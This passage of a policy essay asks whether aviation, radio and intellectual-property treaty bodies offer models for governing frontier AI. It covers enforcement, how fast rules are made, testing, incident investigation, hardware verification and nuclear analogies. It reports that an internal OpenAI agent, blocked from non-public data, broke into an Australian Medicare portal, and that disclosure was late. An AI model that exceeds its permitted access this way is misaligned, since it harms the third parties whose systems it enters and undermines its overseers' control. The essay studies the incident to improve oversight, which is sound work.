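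Norway then said it would not enforce the Board's decisions unless the regulations explicitly required it to. The United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate. In March 2026, after three years, the Board concluded that Norway was in breach of its obligations but that it had no authority to suspend the network's frequency assignments. It again urged both governments to act, and referred the problem to the 2027 radio conference. Iran complained again that June (*Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, ITU, 2026).

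Two governments that usually support the ITU declined to apply the rule for a government they oppose, although it protects every government's control over radio on its territory. Many people will still be glad that Iranians kept their internet access. Alexander describes the Board as settling disputes over space and the airwaves, but in this dispute it could only say who was right.

Starlink has the technology to switch off illegal terminals, and Uganda got it to do so in 24 hours, according to a January 2026 article by de Selding. One likely reason for the difference between Uganda and Iran is that a company hoping for a Ugandan licence has to keep the regulator there content, while American sanctions limit what it could sell in Iran.

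The Board does have power over rights that the ITU registers. It can cancel a satellite network's frequency assignments if nobody uses them, and it can refuse an operator more time to launch. Either decision can take away an operator's place in the queue without any other country's help. An AI organization that provided something developers needed, such as access to a shared computing centre, could likewise withhold it from developers that broke the rules.

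### WIPO without an audit

WIPO has no comparable audit. It publishes its members' laws and advises governments on drafting them on request, but it does not score or red-flag countries. No country is known to have taken another to the International Court of Justice under the Paris or Berne conventions, although both allow it. Governments that wanted penalties got them through TRIPS, which can be enforced with trade sanctions.

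WIPO's procedural treaties need less checking because the people who use them notice breaches. If a patent office demands a document that the Patent Law Treaty does not allow, the applicant's lawyer will probably complain within days. Breaches of AI safety rules would often go unreported. A developer has little reason to complain if a regulator fails to test its model, and the public may not know that the model exists.

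### Whether transparency is enough

ICAO's own audits give little support to Huang's claim in Völkerrechtsblog that states comply without sanctions because their peers can see the differences they file, which are reports of where they depart from ICAO's rules. Just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. About 80% have difficulty identifying the significant ones and publishing them in the official handbook that pilots and airlines consult. So eight decades after the Chicago Convention, states still can't see where many of their peers depart from the rules. ICAO's use of compulsory audits also suggests that self-reporting had not worked.

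Audits provide much better information, and average scores have risen since 2014. But governments know that a bad audit can stop their airlines from getting new routes, so we cannot credit the rise to publicity alone. Julia Morse, a political scientist who contributed to Microsoft's collection, thinks that reputation can be powerful when states have similar priorities but may not be enough when their interests differ.

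The Starlink case comes closer to testing publicity without penalties. Iran asked the ITU to publish a page about the case. The ITU did so after Norway and the United States had expressed concern, so both evidently cared how it would look. Yet at the Board's next meeting, in March 2026, Iran was still reporting unauthorized terminals and the United States was still disputing the Board's authority.

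Publicity probably helps most where a government is willing to comply but short of staff or knowledge. An audit shows the government what is missing and donors where to send help. The FAA sent help to Mexico, whose regulator lacked expertise that penalties alone would not have provided.

If a government is unwilling to comply, somebody else has to act on the information, and Morse warns that outside enforcement assumes clear incentives to punish. Countries usually have those incentives in aviation. When Japan keeps out a badly supervised airline, it protects its own passengers and airports, and travellers can take another airline. The proposal to certify countries' AI regulation also relies on importing countries for enforcement, but they might have to give up a model that is cheaper or better than anything else on sale. Some would be tempted to accept a weak regulator's assurances.

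## Whether treaty bodies can keep pace with AI

Even a rule that every government enforced would do little good if AI changed so much before the rule took effect that it no longer covered the danger. How likely this is depends on how long rules take to come into effect and how much AI improves in the meantime.

### How fast the models change

Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

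The figure is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. The main estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that many of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

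Model generations provide a unit for comparing this pace with rule-making. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 4 about 14 months later, in May 2025, both within METR's comparison period. If the improvement between them counts as one generation, a generation takes 7 months at twice the old pace and 10 months at 1.4 times the old pace. The unit is crude because companies choose when to give a model a new number, but it is good enough for processes that last years.

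### How long the rules take

The last two columns of the table show how many generations would pass if each process took as long today as it did then.

| Process | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to effect | Generations at 7 months each | Generations at 10 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ICAO standard | About 24 months | Often about 8 months | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Urgent ICAO amendment: security rules after 11 September 2001 | 3 months | 7 months | 1.4 | 1.0 |
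| ITU Recommendation: machine learning in 5G networks, 2019 | 19 months, including fast-track approval | None; it is voluntary | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Radio Regulations: 2019 revision | 48 months from fixing the agenda | 13 months | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| WIPO: Marrakesh Treaty | 49 months | 39 months | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| WIPO: genetic resources treaty | Over 24 years | Not yet in force | Over 41 | Over 28 |
| First European standard for the AI Act | 41 months from the Commission's request | 14 months, until the first high-risk rules apply | 7.9 | 5.5 |

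For an ordinary ICAO standard, the conclusion does not depend much on METR's exact figure. At 1.1 times the old pace, 2.5 generations would pass before the standard applied, and at 2.9 times, more than six would. Numerical thresholds would be affected most. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues cite, a developer could match a model at the original threshold with about a twentieth of the computing power by the time the standard applied. But a duty to protect models from theft would still make just as much sense for the fifth generation.

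The ITU's five-week fast track covers only the last stage of making a standard. ITU's *Standards approval* says this stage begins once experts consider a draft mature, and that approval then takes two months on average. The ITU does not use the fast track for standards with regulatory implications. These take about nine months to approve, according to The IT Law Wiki, because governments get more time to comment. A format for recording test results might qualify for the fast track, but a test that decides whether a company may sell its model probably would not.

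Governments have acted much faster after disasters. Within three months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, ICAO's Council adopted stricter rules on airport checks and cockpit protection. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, and that autumn the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference added flight tracking to the agenda of the next radio conference. By November 2015, 20 months after the disappearance, governments had set aside a frequency band in which satellites could pick up aircraft positions. Such decisions usually take four years or more. Governments might also agree AI safety rules quickly after a disaster, but the purpose of those rules is to prevent disasters.

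### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU has already tried to write technical standards to a deadline set by an AI law. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two organizations made up of national standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems.

| Milestone | Original date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One published in October 2026; the rest in development |
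| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The European Parliamentary Research Service gives August 2025 as the second deadline for the standards, while a timeline published by the Council of the EU gives August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the official listing of the one finished standard, EN 18286, on 19 October.

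This looks like failure partly because the original deadline was unrealistic. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), but the Commission allowed less than two for a subject where nobody had written such standards before. The first one took about three and a half years. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average to four years, partly by setting clearer deadlines and letting other organizations contribute. Four years would still be almost seven generations at METR's central estimate.

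CEN and CENELEC had already moved to speed up their process. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. National bodies and the public could still comment on each draft, but if the response was positive, the draft would skip the final vote and the comments would be left for the next version.

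MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several of the standards projects asked for the consensus process back. A year later, the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). So the EU lost some of the consent behind its standards work and had still finished only one standard by October 2026.

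### Ways to make rules faster

International organizations have found several ways to save time, and each gives up some consent or precision.

One way for treaty bodies to keep pace with AI is to put technical detail in documents outside the treaty, which can change without new ratifications. ICAO's rules on dangerous cargo work like this. On 22 February 2016 its Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, because a battery fire could overwhelm an aircraft's fire protection. The ban applied from 1 April, less than six weeks later. ICAO's policy lets the Council act on verified technical specifications without consulting member states, although they should get at least 30 days' notice.

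The drawback is that parliaments ratify a treaty without knowing what later documents will require. Few of them minded this for batteries. In an AI treaty, the amount of computing power above which a developer needs a licence would decide which companies the treaty covered, even though it would look like a technical detail.

Another is tacit acceptance, under which a rule takes effect unless enough states object. ICAO's standards take effect this way, but shipping is a better test because governments there have tried both tacit and express acceptance. Under a 1960 treaty on safety at sea, two-thirds of the parties had to expressly accept an amendment. Governments adopted several sets of amendments, but none took effect. A new treaty in 1974 let most amendments take effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage,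 objected. After the 2001 attacks, governments used this procedure to adopt a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and the code applied from July 2004.

Tacit acceptance saves time by counting silence as consent, but many states struggle to keep up with ICAO's amendments. ICAO therefore has a policy, which the United States quoted in a 2022 paper for ICAO's Assembly, that the Council should not amend any annex more than once a calendar year. Yearly updates would be fairly good for AI, since fewer than two generations would pass between versions at METR's central estimate. Shortening the two years of preparation before each update would be harder.

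Governments can also delegate decisions to experts. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, the commissioners act independently of the states that nominate them and have recommended the standards in 17 of the 19 annexes. The Council still adopts these standards, so states keep the final say.

Under the ITU's fast track, members have four weeks to comment on a draft after a study group agrees that it is ready. If they suggest only editorial corrections, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a further meeting. Otherwise, experts revise it and members get another three weeks to comment. If they still have comments, the draft goes back to the study group. Until 1988, the ITU approved standards only at the end of each four-year study period, according to Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process*.

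One of the first two standards approved on the fast track, in 2001, covered connecting telephone exchanges to local networks, according to Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process*. The procedure suits subjects like this, to which few members object. A single government or company can slow a draft by commenting on it, so a disputed AI test would soon lose its place on the fast track. Removing the right to comment would speed up the procedure but give members less reason to accept the results.

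Finally, a rule can set a performance goal and leave the method open. ICAO's policy is that standards should consist of "broad, mature and stable provisions" on what a system must achieve, with technical specifications in separate documents where possible. After MH370 disappeared, ICAO required airlines to track large aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes, but did not tell them which technology to use. Many airlines could use equipment they already had. The rule, adopted in November 2015, has applied since November 2018.

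A related standard shows the limits of this approach. It requires new large aircraft to transmit their position automatically in an emergency, again without naming a technology. Manufacturers had to develop new equipment, and ICAO postponed the start from 2021 to 2023 and then to 2025. In its 2022 paper, the United States listed this among the standards whose start dates had caused trouble, and said some dates had been unachievable from the outset. An AI rule requiring developers to keep every model under reliable human control could have the same problem, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that control.

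Performance goals are also less precise. A regulator can check a 15-minute interval, but "no substantial help in making a biological weapon" means little until somebody chooses the tests and the pass mark. Two regulators could apply the same words and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

Cihon and colleagues suggest other ways to keep institutions adaptable, including periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires on a fixed date. An expiry date would stop regulators from relying on an old AI test for years. But if renewal needed consensus, one government could end the test by refusing to agree.

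### Slow duties and fast tests

Supporters of treaty bodies can reply that they don't need to keep pace with every model. A treaty could require governments to have frontier models tested, make developers report serious incidents and give inspectors access, while a smaller body kept the tests up to date. ICAO already has a similar arrangement. Under its policy, the Council is to use other standards organizations' work as far as appropriate, after verifying it.

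METR's assessment suggests that a small body could be fast enough. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, roughly a third of a model generation. But METR needed Anthropic's permission for access and could not publish most of its best evidence. A treaty could give inspectors a right of access, which would not need rewriting for every new model.

The AI Act is the closest thing to a trial of this division of labour, and the results are mixed. Legislators fixed the duties in 2024 and left much of the detail to others. For high-risk systems, late standards helped to delay the duties. For general-purpose models, independent experts began drafting the code of practice in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties applied. Companies had less reason to fight over the code because, as the European Parliamentary Research Service notes, it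 does not carry the legal presumption of conformity that an official standard does.

Governments would also care who updates the tests. If a treaty required models to pass the testing network's latest tests, China would have to accept decisions by a group it does not belong to. The new body would therefore need members from both sides, which would slow it down. As a compromise, experts could change the test methods quickly while governments set the pass mark. This would speed up updates to the methods, which change fastest, but governments might keep a pass mark that a new method has made meaningless.

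Duties can go out of date too. Many proposals require a developer to test a model before releasing it. But a company can use a model for research long before release, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI. A treaty that tied every duty to release would miss dangers that arise inside the laboratory. If correcting the treaty took as long as enlarging ICAO's Council did, about 17 generations of models would appear in the meantime. Negotiators could avoid this delay by letting a council of member states redefine when testing must happen, although some parliaments might then refuse to ratify the treaty.

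## How far AI safety resembles aviation, radio and intellectual property

A duty to test AI models before release treats a model like an aircraft, which endangers few people until it flies. Governments might want a rule that no developer may release a frontier model before somebody has tested how well it can attack computer systems without human help. ICAO could not adopt this rule, because Article 37 of the Chicago Convention limits ICAO's standards to air navigation. Testing the comparison therefore requires imagining an AI organization with ICAO's procedures and nearly every state as a member.

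### One rule from drafting to refusal of access

Experts would draft the rule first. Article 57 lets any member state join the technical groups that advise on ICAO's standards, so American and Chinese experts could both take part. They would have to decide which models the rule covers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and a Cambridge researcher, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no threshold for size or computing power. This definition should stay current, but a company could not use it to tell in advance whether its next model needs a test.

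A threshold based on computing power is clearer but easier to avoid. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a developer can transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one, or use less computing power in training and more when the model runs.

The drafters would also need a pass mark. Without one, a developer could discover that its model can hack into banks and release it anyway. An airliner's wing must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and engineers can check this by bending a wing until it breaks. Hacking tests have no agreed equivalent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies a deeper weakness in these tests, which can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

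For example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of success each time it tries a certain attack, and the attempts are independent. It has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 test attempts, but a criminal who let it try 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed. Aviation regulators accept some risk too, but they can estimate it from millions of flights by similar aircraft, whereas a new model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

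States might adopt the AI rule easily, because most have no frontier developer and would lose little by voting for it. The rule would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China. Aviation also has few producers, since American and European companies build most of the world's large airliners. But those companies need foreign airlines to buy their aircraft, and foreign governments can keep an unsafe aircraft out. The AI rule would need foreign customers and governments to put similar pressure on developers.

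Governments would then put the rule into national law. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, as Ansari notes, so Britain would need a new legal power. Negotiators should not copy Article 41 of the Chicago Convention, which exempts aircraft types from a new airworthiness standard if their makers apply for certification within three years after ICAO adopts it. Aircraft take years to design, so manufacturers need this time. A similar exemption for AI would cover about five generations of models, based on METR's central estimate.

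The United States might file a difference stating that it lets companies test their own models. Other governments could then give American test results less weight. But the notice would not show whether a company had skipped testing or built a model without announcing it.

Aviation's practice of auditing the regulator would transfer well to AI. Without seeing a model, auditors could check whether the regulator has the power to demand a test, enough qualified staff and records of its past decisions. They would probably find many weaknesses. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information up to 31 August 2026 and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organization, but weaker in technical evaluation and checking compliance. ICAO's auditors found a similar gap between laws and inspections.

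The last step, refusal of access, is much of what makes the earlier ones effective. Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft on an international flight must carry its certificates, and officials may inspect them and search the aircraft when it lands. A government can do something similar with a model that runs on the developer's own computers, by ordering the company to block local users. It has no such checkpoint for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and copy the parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

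Refusing a foreign AI model would also protect a country less than refusing a foreign aircraft does, because someone abroad could still use the model to attack the country's hospitals or power grid. An importing country would therefore give up a useful product mainly to pressure its developer, and that pressure would be weakest on developers that give their models away.

Radio and intellectual property rules have other advantages that AI safety rules would lack.

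| | Aviation | Radio | Intellectual property | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can check | Loads, distances, maintenance records | Frequency, power, location | Whether an office follows its procedures | Whether a model shows an ability, but not whether it lacks one |
| Who usually notices a breach | Inspectors, or everybody after a crash | The operator that suffers interference | Applicants and owners | Often only the developer |
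| Where a country can act | At its airports | At transmitters on its territory | In its own offices and courts | At companies that host models; hardly anywhere for downloaded copies |

### Models that act before release

A rule tied to release could also have missed one of the most prominent AI incidents of 2026. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. When that failed, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

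Aviation has a better rule for prototypes. Article 31 requires a certificate of airworthiness for every aircraft that flies internationally, whether or not its maker has put it on sale. An AI rule could likewise require the hacking test before a developer first connects a model to the internet.

This would be difficult to apply to every experiment. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and no regulator could approve that many one by one. A regulator could more plausibly approve the closed test environment where the runs take place, and require a full test before any model leaves it. It would then have to check that the environment was really closed, which is a matter of network security and probably easier to judge than what a model might do.

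### What a military exemption would leave

Aviation and radio law exempt armed forces, but the exemptions have limits that matter for AI. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention forbids military aircraft from entering another country's airspace without permission. Under Article 48 of the ITU Constitution, a military radio installation that also carries public communications must generally follow the ordinary rules for that service.

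A military exemption would exclude much more from the hypothetical AI rule. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want AI that can attack computers, and the exemption would let governments build the models that the test is meant to find. Neither rival could use the agreement to learn whether the other was doing so.

The rule would still cover most commercial AI, and American companies invest far more in AI than their government does. Criminals are also more likely to get hold of a public model than a secret military one. Rival governments share an interest in preventing crime and accidents, so they could have reason to accept the rule even if it did not limit their armed forces.

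The exemption could grow, though, because a government might call a company's project a defence project to spare it the test. A bank and an army can use the same model, so inspectors could not tell from the model itself whether the exemption applied. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Hickey's study of the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Hickey argues that AI agreements will need better technical ways of telling permitted systems from restricted ones.

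Negotiators could borrow the ITU's rule on public service. Any model a company offered to the public would need the test, even if the company had first built it for an army. A duty to prevent theft could also still cover military models, since a stolen model would be as dangerous as a public one.

Copying the rule on entering foreign airspace would be harder. No government could send an AI agent into another country's computers without permission, which would ban a good deal of spying. Radar can show a military aircraft crossing a border, but the victim of a computer attack may not know who sent the agent. A country could also use an exempt data centre to train supposedly civilian models out of inspectors' sight.

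The World Internet Conference acknowledges that military AI carries serious risks but leaves it out of its study. An agreement might also leave out military AI to get countries to sign, but governments should then not treat the agreement as a limit on the most dangerous uses of AI.

### Investigating accidents

Aviation's accident investigation rules fit AI more closely than its certification rules do, because countries can investigate accidents without agreeing on a safety standard or excluding anyone's products. Under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, the state where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident opens an inquiry. The state that registered the aircraft may send observers and must be given the findings.

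Under Annex 13 to the Convention, an investigator leads the inquiry, and the other states concerned appoint representatives. AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023) explains that these states get 60 days to comment on a confidential draft of the final report, and that the investigators must either amend the draft or attach the comments. The inquiry's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The table compares the deadlines in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), by the pilots' federation IFALPA, with what happened after the Medicare breach.

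| Step | Under Annex 13 | After the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The authorities notify the other states concerned | OpenAI emailed an Australian agency after 83 days |
| Investigation | An official investigator leads, with representatives of other states | OpenAI reviewed its own agent; Australian agencies held a "rapid review" |
| First account of the facts | A preliminary report within 30 days | The government had made the breach public by 24 September, 97 days afterwards |
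| Full account | A public report within 12 months, or an interim statement on each anniversary | No comparable duty; a minister released almost 100 pages of messages at a senator's request |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there did not open the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. An international list of contact points, with somebody on duty at each, could have saved most of those nine days at little cost.

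An OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's Medicare portal reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also described the breach in a speech at the UN (Hollingworth, 2026).

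That was the company's account of its own agent, though it may well be true. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they run, argues that aviation reporting works because airlines, regulators and investigators are separate. Otherwise airlines tend to suppress reports, or regulators politicize them. OpenAI was both operator and investigator, while the Australian government was the victim and was also preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. An independent investigator would have been more credible than either.

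An AI version of Annex 13 would need some changes. A crash is obvious, whereas nobody outside OpenAI is known to have noticed this breach before the company reported it. A 30-day deadline from the date of the breach would have passed on 19 July, apparently before OpenAI knew. A deadline that started only on discovery would reward companies for not looking. Developers would therefore also have to search their agents' records regularly.

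Investigators would need access to those records too. An aircraft's wreckage and flight recorders usually end up in the country where it crashed, but an AI agent's records stay with its developer, often in another country. OpenAI offered Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, but a treaty could give countries a right to both.

Governments would also have to choose which incidents deserve a full inquiry. Article 26 covers accidents that kill or seriously injure someone, or that indicate a serious technical defect. The Medicare breach might qualify only as evidence of a defect. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that draws on news reports, so wider coverage may explain part of the rise. Still, no international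 body could investigate thousands of cases a year. Hatz cites Ortega's proposal that developers decide in advance which events to report, but a common list would be safer because a company could leave embarrassing events off its own.

Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's 2026 assessment had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Governments can set up these missing procedures more easily than they can resolve a disagreement about which models are too dangerous to release.

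### Checking the hardware

Some researchers want to verify AI agreements by monitoring computer chips, because inspectors can count chips even if they cannot measure everything a model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and divide the work into three tasks: watching the chips in declared data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. The proposals concentrate on watching declared data centres.

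New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Governments would have fewer places to watch than aviation regulators do.

Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which located data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced about 78% to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could do better. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller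 ones.

A site of that size could already train a powerful model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At 40% of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s could perform that many in about a month. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell tenfold in two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, 1,000 chips could then produce an equally capable model in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other two tasks. Even that conclusion may be optimistic, because they leave out consumer graphics chips and don't consider whether governments would accept the methods, only whether they work technically.

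Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to monitor, verify or enforce AI rules. A few of them show how much their readiness varies.

| Method | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Usable now | Takes many people and cannot run continuously |
| Recognizing AI training from power and network use | Usable now if the operator cooperates | 95% accurate in trials, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
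| Locating chips by how long their signals take | Near-term | Special equipment might fake a location |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | 18 months to four years to develop, then four more to spread |
| Requiring several governments to approve a training run electronically | Speculative | No prototype exists |

The methods a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Counting operations on chips, for example, would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, and more countries may be making chips by then. Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA does with nuclear material, because nobody can make a chip that a determined government couldn't alter.

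Rivals would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would give inspectors evidence of how the chips were used, but they would still have to interpret it.

Hardware checks suit limits on training better than limits on what models can do. They would help with the hypothetical hacking rule by exposing a large training run that a developer had not declared, but they could not show whether the finished model was able to break into a bank, or whether anyone had tested it properly. Once a developer published the parameters, people could also run the model on chips outside the inspected sites.

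*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds a political objection, warning that poorer countries could end up with verification systems they can use but not govern. Their cooperation matters because a developer could hide chips in a country that had little say in the system and no reason to support it.

### What nuclear history can teach

Researchers often compare international work on AI safety with the control of nuclear material. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They compare the two technologies because both have peaceful and military uses, confer strategic power and could do enormous harm. Advanced chips are also somewhat like enriched uranium, because both are physical ingredients that governments can try to control.

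AI and nuclear technology are very different. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and a model, unlike uranium, can be copied by thousands of people. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds the problem of proving that a model lacks an ability, and warns that an "IAEA for AI" might copy the agency's form without the knowledge its inspections rely on.

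Baker (2023), whom Hatz cites, is more hopeful, and thinks the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings support this for large data centres, but much less for small ones. Ansari's timelines suggest that work on some of the methods needed to start several years ago.

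Many of the works that Hatz reviewed reject copying any single institution and prefer to combine parts of several. *Beyond Training* finds that none of its three models, which include aviation reporting and arms control, fits AI one-to-one. It also finds that the four institutions proposed by Ho and colleagues do not match any of the three, and considers the design question open. These are good reasons not to replicate ICAO or the IAEA, but weaker reasons to ignore them, because AI needs to share only the features that make a borrowed procedure work. Accident investigation, for example, needs evidence and an independent investigator, and both are possible for AI even though an AI model is very different from an aircraft.

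Hatz argues that failures and differences can be instructive too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two powers agreed on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only when each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, China is unlikely to accept AI rules that preserve an American lead, however well inspectors could verify compliance.

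Nuclear history also suggests that governments may consider bold proposals for only a short time. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 leaders were so shocked by the bomb that they seriously discussed plans that would normally have looked naive. An AI disaster might have a similar effect, and a tested method of inspection would then be more useful than an outline of one. But Zaidi and Dafoe studied only one case, in which the discussions did not lead to an agreement.
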